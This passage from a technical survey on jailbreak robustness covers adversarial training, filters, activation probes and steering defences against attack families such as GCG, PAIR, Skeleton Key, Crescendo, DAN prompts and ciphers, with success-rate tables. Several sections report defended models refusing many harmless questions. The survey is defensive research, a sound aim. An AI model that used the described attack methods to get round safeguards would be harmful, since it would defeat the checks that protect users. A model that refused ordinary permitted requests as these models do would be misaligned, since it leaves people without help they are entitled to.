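Training against strong elastic deformation made models more robust to it but less robust to all four other types of attack. This pattern held across strengths, so an unlucky choice of limit can't explain it. Robustness transferred better from training against $\ell_2$ attacks than from training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the type researchers most often trained against. Compared with $\ell_\infty$ training, $\ell_2$ training gave slightly lower accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks but higher accuracy against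 every other type.

### Training on stacked changes

Later researchers trained on combinations as well as on separate types. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, applied up to six changes in sequence: hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation and $\ell_\infty$ noise. Each change $A_k$ has a setting $\delta_k$, such as the angle of rotation, and the attack searches for the worst settings and the worst order $\pi$. Training then solves

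$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\pi,\,\delta}\ L\Big(f_\theta\big(A_{\pi(n)}(\cdots A_{\pi(1)}(x;\delta_{\pi(1)})\cdots;\delta_{\pi(n)})\big),\, y\Big)\Big].$$

Unlike the mixed attacks of Tramèr and Boneh, these do not share a limit, so each change can use its full range. This is closer to how attackers stack jailbreaks. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were:

| Training | No attack | Five changes, without $\ell_\infty$ | All six |
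|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 44.2% | 0.0% |
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 87.0% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
| Stacked changes | 82.1% | 66.6% | 21.8% |

Models trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks were half as accurate under the five colour and rotation changes as models with no defence. Training on stacks of changes helped, but the model still classified only 21.8% of images correctly under all six. The order of the changes also mattered, since the same model scored 32.3% when they came in random order. On ImageNet, training on stacks raised accuracy under all six changes from 2.8% to 11.8%.

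The stacked training used the same six changes as the test, so these results provide little evidence about unfamiliar ones. Hsiung and colleagues also tested two models trained with perceptual adversarial training, a method others had designed to defend against unforeseen attacks. It limits how different an attacked image can look from the original, as estimated by a neural network. Both models scored 2.5% under all six changes.

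### Progress on several types, and on unseen ones

In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) tried to reduce the conflict between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ training. They had noticed that a model robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks lost much of that robustness after a single pass through the training data with $\ell_1$ attacks. For images the model still classifies correctly under one of the attacks, their method penalises differences between its predictions for the two attacked versions.

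On CIFAR-10, this gave a union accuracy of 44.6% over $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, compared with 44.0% for the worst-case training that Tramèr and Boneh proposed five years earlier. Results varied by about 0.6 points between training runs, so the methods were practically tied. Larger models already trained with extra data reached up to 53.3%.

Gains since then have been small. *S2O* (2026) adds a training term that reduces correlations between the model's weights. Combined with Jiang and Singh's method, it raised union accuracy from 59.1% to 59.9% under one set of limits and from 37.1% to 37.5% under another. The second set allows larger $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ changes, which lowers accuracy far more than the new term raises it. Published figures can also differ in what "union" means. *Generalist++* (2025) uses it for the average accuracy over two types of attack, which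 is usually higher than the share of images classified correctly under both.

Jiang and Singh also tested models on six types of attack that their training had not included: fog, snow, striped patterns, elastic deformation, JPEG changes and unlimited changes to a few pixels. A model trained only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks averaged 46.2% accuracy over the six, and their model, trained on more than one type, averaged 50.9%. The share of images classified correctly under all six rose from 19.1% to 26.1%. Training on several types therefore helped modestly against unseen ones, but not against every type. Against fog, for example, the model trained on $\ell_2$ attacks scored 48.7% and theirs 40.5%.

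Other defences try not to depend on a list of attacks. Purification cleans up an image before it reaches the classifier. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that purification generalises to unseen attacks better than adversarial training, but that methods based on a generative model can fail on unfamiliar images. For example, a purifier trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 tends to turn images from a 100-class collection into images of those ten classes. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes a defence that keeps training the model as new attacks appear.

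Detectors can score much higher than this when the "unseen" attacks resemble the one used in training. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a detector trained on one attack averaged 99.8% accuracy on others, but those others were all gradient-based, and several were variants of the training attack. The same problem arises when a jailbreak detector is tested on one persuasion prompt after training on its paraphrases.

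The boundaries between types of attack can depend on the model. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) limited how much an $\ell_1$ attack could change any one pixel, which forced it to spread its changes more widely. On a standard ImageNet classifier, the typical largest change to a pixel fell from 0.457 to 0.016, on a scale where 1 is a pixel's full range, and the attack kept most of its effect. On models trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, one of the two $\ell_1$ attacks could not be spread out at all without losing too many successes, although the other could. Two types of attack may therefore overlap on an undefended model but become distinct once developers defend against one of them.

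### What carries over to text

The training formulas also apply to text if the allowed changes $S_i$ become sets of attack operators, and developers train language models on attacked prompts. But the inner maximum is much less well defined. A limit on pixel changes defines the set of images to search and more or less guarantees that a picture of a cat still shows a cat. A jailbreak can replace every word of a request, so no similar limit covers all the ways of making the same request. A developer can find the worst prompt in a chosen list, or the worst one found by a particular search, but a different search may find a worse one.

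The theorem's limits of $2\eta$ and 2 have no counterpart in text. Neither does the mixed attacker, since it makes little sense to apply half of a Base64 encoding and half of a persona. The finding that an attacker gains little by mixing $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ changes is therefore no reason to expect stacked jailbreaks to be weak. The advice to test a range of strengths still applies, but the tester would vary the number of attempts, or of invented examples in the prompt, instead of the pixel limit.

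The central step of the proof doesn't need a distance at all. It only needs two attacked inputs that look the same but require different answers. For language models, the conflict is usually with harmless requests, because an attacker wants an answer to a harmful request and rarely gains from making the model refuse a harmless one. Suppose an attacker uses decomposition and asks about flour in exactly the words a baker would use. If the model sees only that message, then

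$$\Pr(\text{refuses the attacker}) + \Pr(\text{answers the baker}) = 1.$$

No training can improve both unless the model also gets more context.

Encodings are a more hopeful case. In the artificial task, one attack or the other could reverse every useful feature. An attacker who wants a useful answer to an encoded request can't do this, because the target model must still be able to recover the request's meaning. A safeguard that is as good at decoding as the target model could, in principle, judge that meaning whatever the cipher. The proof doesn't rule out a safeguard that resists many encodings at once, although it doesn't show that training will produce one.

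## Which unseen attacks trained language models resist

In experiments so far, language models trained on attacks usually resist other attacks that resemble those in their training data, even if the exact prompts are new. Their protection against attacks that work differently is less consistent, and some models gain it partly by refusing harmless requests as well.

### The training loop

Classifiers are the easiest language models to study, because an attack either turns a correct answer into a wrong one or doesn't, and no judge has to grade the result. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained models to classify text, for example by deciding whether an email was spam or which of two conversations was more harmless. Their main set of models, the Pythia family, ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Each round of adversarial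 training went as follows:

1. Attack the current model to produce 200 new attacked examples.
2. Add them to a pool that holds the attacked examples from all earlier rounds.
3. Draw 1,000 examples for training. Up to 800 come from the pool, with a preference for recent ones and ones the model gets badly wrong. The rest are clean.
4. Train the model on these examples, then start again with a slightly stronger attack.

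The attack has to grow stronger during training because the model soon resists an attack of fixed strength, which then yields hardly any examples to train on. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds of training. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size tested.

Accuracy on clean examples usually stayed the same or improved. For a classifier, this is the nearest equivalent to not refusing harmless requests, but it's less reassuring because a spam filter must give one of two answers and so can't start refusing, as a chatbot can.

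### A new attack, or the old one in a new place

All three attacks in the study add a meaningless string to the end of the prompt. GCG, the gradient-guided search, is the strongest. BEAST builds its string one token at a time without gradients. The weakest attack keeps trying random tokens until some of them work. Howe and colleagues trained models on one attack and tested them on another, or on GCG with the string moved elsewhere:

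| Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | GCG with twice as many search steps | Models of every size kept their protection |
| GCG | BEAST | Models of every size gained protection, roughly in line with their resistance to GCG |
| Random tokens | GCG | Success against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%; large models gained less |
| GCG at the end | GCG string 90% of the way through the text | Large models kept most of their protection; small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
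| GCG at the end | GCG string at the start | No model was reliably protected |

The results for random tokens suggest that large models need to train on a strong attack to resist one. Howe and colleagues suspect that training on random strings gives small models a simple skill that large models already have, such as ignoring odd text at the end. Small models also had more room to improve, since GCG initially succeeded against them on nearly all examples.

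Larger models were better at transferring their protection when the attack string moved only a little, though the size needed depended on the task. In a second model family, Qwen2.5, even the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, transferred its protection on the spam task, but not on the harder task of comparing conversations for harmlessness.

Howe and colleagues interpret the failure against strings at the start of the prompt as evidence that protection extends only so far beyond the training data. But the attack may also be stronger there. These models read from left to right, so a string at the start can affect how the model processes the whole email, while a string at the end can't. The test also used only one training run because the attack required so much computation. Still, a developer who trains a model only on suffixes can't assume it has learned to ignore strange text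 wherever it appears.

The study also found that when the defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, an attacker could keep a success rate of 2% with less than double the computing power it had needed before. The defender was at an even greater disadvantage when the attack differed from the one used in training. Attacks on larger models needed more computing power relative to the amount used for adversarial training, so the defender could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues.

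### From suffixes to reworded requests

*HarmBench* (2024) applied the same loop to a chatbot. GCG takes about 20 minutes to produce one string for a model with 7 billion parameters, which is far too slow for training. The defence, called R2D2, therefore keeps a pool of 180 requests with attack strings attached and improves the strings gradually. At each of 500 training steps, R2D2 picks eight requests from the pool, runs five more GCG steps on their strings and trains the model on the results. Every 50 training steps, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the strings varied.

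For an attacked request $x$, let $t$ be the start of a harmful answer and $r$ a fixed refusal. The training minimises

$$-\log\big(1 - p_\theta(t \mid x)\big) \;-\; \log p_\theta(r \mid x) \;+\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{chat}}.$$

The first term makes the harmful answer less likely and the second makes the refusal more likely. The last term trains the model on ordinary conversations so that it stays useful.

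The table compares the success rates of several attacks on R2D2 and on Zephyr 7B, a chatbot built from the same base model:

| Attack | Method | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Searches for a suffix | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Uses fixed templates | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves human-written templates | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| PAP | Adds persuasive arguments | 32.9% | 24.3% |
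| Stochastic few-shot | Has a model write new prompts from earlier examples | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| PAIR | Has a model rewrite the prompt repeatedly | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | Does the same along several branches | 66.5% | 60.8% |

R2D2 resists suffixes well but offers little protection against prompts that a language model has reworded. *HarmBench* attributes the difference to the reworded prompts having little resemblance to GCG, and concludes that developers may need to train models on several kinds of attack.

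Resemblance can't be the whole explanation, because the human templates don't look like GCG strings either. Zephyr's developers had not trained it to avoid harmful answers. On the benchmark's 200 standard requests, plain requests, made without an attack, succeeded 83.0% of the time on Zephyr and 1.0% on R2D2. Learning to refuse plain requests could therefore account for much of the improvement against templates. A third model, trained to refuse only plain requests, would show how much training on the suffixes contributed.

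R2D2 also refuses many harmless questions, a problem that the original evaluation did not bring out. It scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, somewhat below the 6.5 of a similar model. *MixAT* (2025) later tested it on XSTest, the set of innocent questions that sound dangerous, and R2D2 refused 66.4% of them, compared with 1.2% for Zephyr.

The two studies' results differ on which rewording methods succeed. In *MixAT*, PAIR succeeded on only 7.5% of requests against R2D2 and TAP on 15.0%, but PAP succeeded on 65.0%. These percentages are imprecise because the evaluation used 40 requests, but the small sample can't explain gaps this large between the studies, so the attacks' settings probably differed. In both studies, suffixes almost never worked and at least one rewording method worked most of the time.

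### Training on altered internal states

GCG is slow because it has to search by swapping one separate token for another and can't move smoothly between them. Inside the model, each token becomes a list of numbers called an embedding, and gradients show directly how to change those numbers to make a harmful answer more likely. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) trains models on embeddings altered in this way, to make the models robust to real text attacks while keeping them helpful.

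*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) makes the changes deeper inside the model, in the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Different prompts might produce similar internal states, so training on those states could in principle protect against prompts that nobody has thought of.

If $\delta$ is the change and $\epsilon$ its maximum size, a simplified version of the embedding method solves

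$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\ \log p_\theta(t \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(r \mid x+\delta)\Big],$$

with an extra term to preserve ordinary behaviour. This is close to the formula for images, and it restores the distance limit that text lacks. The trouble is that most altered embeddings don't correspond to any text. The model may learn to resist inputs that no attacker can type, while a persuasive rewrite of the request lies far outside the limit.

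*MixAT* tries to cover both cases. Its method starts from a PAP rewrite and then alters the embeddings of the rewritten text. In the default version, half of the training batches use these stacked attacks and the other half alter the embeddings of plain harmful requests. The study compared this with training on each type of attack alone, and with a version that uses both types but never stacks them. For Zephyr 7B, the success rates were:

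| Training on | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Human jailbreaks | Any attack | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 1.2% |
| Altered embeddings | 25.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Altered internal states | 62.5% | 85.0% | 45.0% | 80.0% | 97.5% | 6.8% |
| PAP | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 6.0% |
| PAP and altered embeddings, separately | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 52.8% |
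| PAP and altered embeddings, stacked | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 26.0% |
| The stacked version, with some GCG | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 43.6% |

"Any attack" is the union success rate, which also includes TAP, AutoDAN and plain requests. The refusals are for XSTest.

Training on PAP alone worked well against PAIR, which also produces fluent rewrites, but GCG and human jailbreaks still succeeded more than half the time. Training on altered embeddings protected much better against GCG and human templates than against PAIR. Models trained on both PAP and altered embeddings resisted all the attacks in the table fairly well. The training data for the version without GCG included neither GCG attacks nor human templates, so its resistance to them transferred from training on other attacks.

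Training on PAP does not necessarily protect a model against other fluent rewrites. Qwen2.5-32B trained only on PAP still complied with 92.5% of requests under PAIR and 35.0% under PAP itself. The stacked version reduced the union success rate on Qwen2.5-32B to 7.5%.

Stacked training gave a lower union success rate than separate training on both models. The difference was only three requests out of 40 on Zephyr and five on Llama 3 8B, where the rates were 25.0% for stacked training and 37.5% for separate training. Stacked training also led to fewer refusals of harmless questions on both models. These results favour training on combinations, though half of this combination is a change to embeddings, which an attacker who can only type text could not make.

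The row for altered internal states probably understates how well that method works. The researchers had trouble tuning it, and their alternative version had a union success rate of 52.5% but refused 61.6% of the harmless questions. The version of Llama 3 8B that the method's developers released did better, with a union success rate of 40.0% and refusals on 36.4% of the harmless questions. The stacked version of the same model was more robust but refused 60.0% of those questions, so a developer could reasonably prefer either.

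High refusal rates can't fully explain these models' robustness. The version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on altered embeddings refused 58.0% of harmless questions, yet at least one attack succeeded on 82.5% of harmful requests. The stacked version refused slightly fewer harmless questions, 52.8%, and was far more robust. Still, few people would want a chatbot that refuses half of these questions.

*MixAT* also offers evidence that the loop itself matters. When the researchers generated all the attacks in advance against the original model, instead of against the model as it changed, the union success rate rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B. (The study gives the Zephyr figure for the normal version as 12.5% in one place and 15.0% in another.)

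### Training on combined tactics

Training on many ready-made attacks can still work well if the attacks are varied enough. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) used the WildTeaming tool to build WildJailbreak, a collection of 262,000 prompts with suitable answers. It contains plain harmful requests, plain harmless requests that sound dangerous, harmful jailbreaks, and harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks. A language model created each harmful jailbreak by applying two to seven tactics chosen at random from those found in real users' chats.

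The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 300,000 ordinary examples and 200,000 from WildJailbreak, then repeated the training with parts of the collection left out. They tested the models on new prompts from WildJailbreak and on "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts from a separate collection:

| Safety data used | Plain harmful requests answered | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | Harmless XSTest questions refused | Harmless jailbreak-like prompts refused |
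|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| All four parts | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Plain requests only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreak-style prompts only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Both harmful parts | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
| Harmful jailbreaks only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 7.2% | 54.8% |

Training on plain harmful requests did little to protect the model against jailbreaks, and training only on jailbreaks left it answering a fifth to a third of plain harmful requests. A model can apparently learn to recognise a jailbreak technique without learning much about the harmful request inside it.

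Without the harmless examples, the model refused over half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, much as Claude v1.3 had refused anything in a role-play format. DAN attacks also succeeded more often, 36.7% of the time instead of 14.0%. With jailbreak-style data alone, removing the harmless prompts raised the rate from 16.0% to 44.3%. Perhaps a model trained only on harmful jailbreaks learns to refuse their style, which DAN prompts don't share. If some prompts in that style are harmless, the model has to learn to judge prompts by what they ask for, which would also help it resist attacks in other styles. The models without harmless examples may also have been trained on less safety data, which could explain some of the difference.

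On JailbreakTrigger, a second outside test, the model refused 60.0% of simple template attacks when trained without safety data and 86.8% when trained on all four parts of the safety data. Training on plain requests alone raised the rate to 79.8%, so most of the gain didn't depend on training on jailbreaks.

Neither test holds out a family of attacks from training. The tactics came from real users' chats, and some of those users had probably tried DAN prompts. The wording was therefore new to the model, but the techniques may not have been. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* also doesn't include a model trained on one tactic per prompt. Its results show that training on varied attacks together with harmless lookalikes is useful, but they can't show whether combining tactics helped.

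### Ordinary requests outside the training data

Models trained on elaborate attacks can still fail on simple changes of wording. A model may refuse a request with an optimised suffix but answer the same request in the past tense or in a language with little training data. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that developers have concentrated on finding the worst change to each training request and neglected the variety of requests they start with. A search that starts from an English request in the present tense may never get near its past-tense version.

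Their solution is to work backwards from harmful answers. They use a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, while ordinary language models write from left to right. They give it the opening of a harmful answer and have it write requests that might have come before it. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, it writes 1,000 requests, and they keep the 16 that work best on the model they want to protect. They then alter the embeddings of these requests during training, much as *MixAT* does with persuasive rewrites.

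Hu and colleagues report that this makes models considerably more robust than earlier methods do. They also prove a bound on how far the training can miss its target. Let $R_{\text{pop}}$ be the average loss over the real distribution of requests and $R_{\text{diff}}$ the average over the generated ones. If no single loss exceeds $M$ in size and the two distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on average (in total variation distance, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap), then

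$$|R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{diff}}| \le 2M\varepsilon.$$

This is reassuring about common requests but not about rare ones. Suppose one real request in 1,000 is in some obscure cipher, and the diffusion model never writes in it but otherwise matches the real distribution. Then $\varepsilon$ is only 0.001 and, with losses between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.002, even if the trained model fails on every request in that cipher. An attacker can use the cipher every time. The method is therefore a promising answer to past-tense requests and common translations, but the proof gives little assurance against unusual encodings.

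### Reasoning about the attack

Another approach is to train the model to work out what an attacker has done to a request. In *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe jailbreaks as combinations of basic operations, such as replacing, translating or reordering words. They identified 21 operations in 13 known techniques. The model first learns from worked examples to read the whole prompt before checking suspicious parts for these operations and inferring the real aim. Next, reinforcement learning rewards it for correct and consistent reasoning. It can also earn a bonus for identifying an operation that isn't among the 21.

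Pu and colleagues tested the model on three older attacks that the operations largely cover and four newer ones that they believe the operations do not cover. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on 100 harmful requests. The averages were calculated from the published rates.

| Defence | Older attacks, average | Newer attacks, average | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 91.7% | 15.1% |
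| STAIR | 36.0% | 47.9% | 6.3% |
| R2D | 7.0% | 29.1% | 11.5% |
| SafeDecoding | 4.3% | 9.8% | 15.2% |
| Reasoning about operations | 0.7% | 4.2% | 8.2% |

The refusals are for OR-Bench, another set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. Unlike most of the training methods above, reasoning about operations made the model both more robust and less likely to refuse harmless requests. STAIR and R2D, which also train the model to reason about safety, reduced refusals too, but they protected less well against the newer attacks, so reasoning in general doesn't guarantee transfer. SafeDecoding, which adjusts how the model chooses its next words, came fairly close to the best result without this kind of reasoning.

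The worked examples alone reduced the newer attacks' average success rate to 24.6%, and ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it to 14.9%. The bonus for new operations seems to account for the rest of the improvement. One row of this comparison is unreliable, because the figures for the full method on Qwen are identical to those the study reports elsewhere for Llama. Qwen's average in the main results, 4.2%, supports the same conclusion.

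It is unclear how new the newer attacks are. Pu and colleagues give "syntactic inversion" as an example of an operation, and the newer FlipAttack reverses the order of the text. QueryAttack, also newer, rewrites requests in the style of a database query, while the older CodeAttack hides them in code. FlipAttack and QueryAttack are the study's closest tests of unfamiliar encodings. FlipAttack was the most successful of the newer attacks, at 6.3%, and R2D did much worse against it, at 32.5%. The study did not test multi-turn attacks, where a model would have to recognise an operation spread over several messages.

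Pu and colleagues also varied which attacks supplied the training operations. They drew two or three attacks at random from a set of five, trained the model on their operations and tested it on the remaining attacks. Protection transferred well from CodeAttack and ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and places it in a fictional or technical scenario. It transferred less well from PAIR and FlipAttack. They suggest that CodeAttack and ReNeLLM use broader operations that other attacks share, such as nesting a request in a scenario, while FlipAttack's way of adding noise is more unusual.

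This explanation is plausible, but the two models faced different tests. The one trained on CodeAttack and ReNeLLM was tested against PAIR, FlipAttack and an attack that uses function calls, and the other against CodeAttack, ReNeLLM and the function-call attack. PAIR is the weakest of the five, with a success rate of 29.8% on the undefended model, compared with 78.7% to 94.4% for the rest. On that model, the attacks in the first test have an average success rate of about 71%, and those in the second about 87%. Some of the apparent advantage of training on CodeAttack and ReNeLLM may therefore come from the easier test.

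## Whether filters and internal detectors recognise unseen attack families

Instead of retraining a model, developers can add a separate safeguard that checks prompts or adjusts how the model processes them. This is usually cheaper, and they can update the safeguard when a new attack appears. But the safeguard will recognise an unfamiliar attack only if that attack has something in common with the examples used to build it.

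### What each safeguard looks for

| Safeguard | What it reads | What it does | What it needs attacks to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | The words of the prompt or the answer | Blocks text that it scores as harmful | Recognisable wording or meaning |
| Activation probe | The numbers the model computes as it reads the prompt | Flags the prompt | Similar internal states |
| Steering defence | The same numbers | Changes them so that the model refuses | An internal sign of harm that the change can act on |

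A text classifier is often a language model that the developer either trains on labelled examples or asks whether a prompt is harmful. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (2025) are a well-known trained example. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) cite them as evidence that such classifiers can work well, but point out that checking every conversation with a comparably capable model could double running costs.

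A probe costs far less because the model has already computed the numbers it needs, called activations. Let $x_j$ be the list of activations for token $j$ at one layer near the middle of the model. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the simplest probe computes

$$\text{score} = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j + b\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Training on harmful and harmless prompts sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, and the probe flags any prompt that scores above a chosen threshold. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far a prompt lies along it.

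Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, describe a steering defence that makes some of a model's attention heads count for more and others for less. It leaves the model's own weights alone and multiplies the output of a fifth of the heads by

$$\alpha = \exp\!\Big[\log 5 \cdot \tanh\!\Big(\frac{\tilde q^\top w}{\sqrt d} + b\Big)\Big].$$

Here $\tilde q$ is the head's query, a list of $d$ numbers that determines which parts of the text the head uses. $\alpha$ is between 1/5 and 5. Training determines the heads, $w$ and $b$ so that the model refuses the harmful examples and answers the harmless ones as before. The scaling applies only while the model reads the prompt.

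Probes and steering can work only if the model's activations still separate harmful requests from harmless ones during an attack. In role-play experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues, the activations still separated them at the tokens of the request itself, so a safeguard that reads the activations there might detect a harmful request even when the model goes on to answer it.

### One example and a thousand variants

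*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers repair a filter quickly after each new attack instead of looking for one that withstands every attack. A developer who finds a successful jailbreak gives it to a language model, which summarises the strategy and then writes similar prompts for other harmful requests. The developer then trains the filter on these variants together with harmless prompts.

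The researchers tested this on six strategies. For each, they gave the filter examples of one version and later tested it on new prompts of that version and on a variant it had not seen:

| Strategy | Version the filter learned from | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model keeps rewriting the prompt | The same, with translated words, random characters and misspellings |
| ReNeLLM | The request sits inside a table or a Python script | The request sits inside a paragraph to complete |
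| Skeleton Key | The prompt asks for a warning instead of a refusal | The same, with an order to begin by agreeing |
| Many examples | Invented exchanges precede the request | More exchanges |
| Crescendo | The conversation escalates step by step | The same, in Base64 or with digits in place of letters |
| Cipher | Caesar cipher or ASCII codes | Morse code |

Of five ways to use the variants, fine-tuning the filter worked best. After one observed example per strategy, with up to 1,000 generated variants of each, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the observed versions and by 93.6% on the unseen variants, averaged over three target models. Refusals of harmless prompts hardly rose. Without the generated variants, the average attack success rate over both test sets was about 12%, compared with 1.3% with them.

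A method that needed less computation had a language model write search patterns to match the text of the attacks. It also did well on the observed versions but lost much more of its protection on unseen variants, presumably because the patterns depended on exact wording.

Three of the unseen variants add a second technique to an attack the filter was trained on: character changes to PAIR, a demand for agreement to Skeleton Key, and an encoding to Crescendo. The high average therefore suggests that a filter can often recognise an attack from its training data when it is combined with another technique. However, the filter was also trained on encoded prompts from the cipher strategy, so both parts of the encoded Crescendo variant resembled attacks in its training data.

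The filter was trained on an example of every strategy, so this did not test it on an unseen attack family. Its training data had no Morse code but did include other prompts with coded messages. A stricter test would remove the whole cipher strategy from training.

The approach also works only if the developer can find successful jailbreaks after they happen. Peng and colleagues accept that it may be inadequate when a single harmful answer can do serious damage, because the repair comes too late.

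### Training without jailbreaks

Obidov and colleagues trained AttentionSwitch on 15 plain harmful requests and 15 harmless ones, without any jailbreaks. They tested it on nine types of harmful prompt and compared it with versions trained on 15 human-written jailbreaks, on 15 GCG prompts, or on five of each type. The table shows averages over five open models. The figures for the undefended models are calculated from the published rates.

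| Harmful training examples | Harmful prompts rejected | Ordinary requests answered | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71.2% | 99.1% | 8.6% |
| Plain requests | 96.4% | 98.5% | 10.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 98.3% | 97.0% | 11.1% |
| GCG | 97.2% | 98.0% | 11.4% |
| Five of each | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% |

Training on several attack families brought no clear benefit here. The defence trained on human-written jailbreaks rejected slightly more attacks than the one trained on a mix of families, but with only five examples per family, this was a weak test of whether variety helps.

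The test set makes the defence look stronger than it is, because six of its nine types are strings found by automated search and another is the plain request. The undefended models already rejected 71.2% of the prompts. PAIR is a harder test, since its prompts are fluent and the undefended models rejected only 48.9% of them. After training on plain requests, the models rejected 93.8% of PAIR prompts, and the share of human-written jailbreaks they rejected rose from 57.2% to 94.4%. The training therefore also protected against attacks that look nothing like its examples. The test set doesn't separately test ciphers, decomposition or multi-turn escalation.

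Obidov and colleagues also fine-tuned whole models on 30 examples. These models rejected 96.1% of attacks but answered only 24.6% of ordinary requests. AttentionSwitch avoided this over-refusal, which makes its result much more convincing.

The result contrasts with *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, where training on plain requests gave little protection against jailbreaks. Those jailbreaks combined several tactics, and the training changed the model's weights instead of scaling its heads. Telling which difference matters would require testing both methods on the same attacks.

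### Probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. They trained the probes on plain requests and invented conversations, without any of the jailbreaks used in the tests. In one test, they applied publicly known jailbreaks to plain requests. In another, they used stories in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had hidden the request, after automatically checking that the answers were harmful.

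| Detector | Plain requests missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Stories missed | Harmless short prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.3% |
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 1.1% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 1.0% |
| Probe the researchers selected | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 0.7% |

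The first linear probe probably failed on an unseen family because it averaged over the whole prompt, diluting the harmful request with the harmless words around it, rather than because the attacks were unfamiliar. The second probe learns its weights in the same way, but it computes a moving average along the prompt and uses the highest value. It missed only 3.0% of the known jailbreaks, with about the same rate of false alarms on short prompts as the first, so the harmful request was still detectable.

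The moving average flagged 13.6% of very long harmless coding prompts and 75.4% of harmless conversations about security. The selected probe avoids most of these false alarms by learning which tokens to weight more heavily within short stretches of text, then taking the highest score from any stretch.

That probe missed fewer of the known jailbreaks than of the plain requests they were built from, perhaps because the added instructions strengthened the internal signs of harm. But it missed 42.5% of requests hidden in a story, so a low miss rate on well-known jailbreaks is weak evidence that a probe will catch attacks that disguise the request.

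The selected probe also missed 26.3% of multi-turn attacks, even though its training included conversations of this type, so unfamiliarity can't explain every miss. Some requests may be hard to tell from legitimate security work, and Kramár and colleagues suspect that some labels are wrong.

They also combined a probe with a language model. The probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a lower overall error than either detector alone, though the error bars are wide. However, the language model can't correct the probe on prompts it never receives, such as a story that the probe confidently scores low.

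### Detecting unusual prompts

Another approach is to learn what harmless prompts look like and flag anything unusual. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a detector called MTK. At each layer, MTK ranks stored prompts by how close their activations are to the new prompt's, and records the rank of the nearest harmless ones. These ranks form a sequence across the layers. A standard outlier detector, trained only on sequences from harmless prompts, flags the new prompt if its sequence is unusual.

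The researchers expect harmless prompts to stay near other harmless prompts through all the model's layers. They expect a jailbreak to start near plain harmful requests and move towards harmless ones in later layers, as the attack gets past the model's tendency to refuse. MTK checks for that movement, so in principle it needs no examples of jailbreaks.

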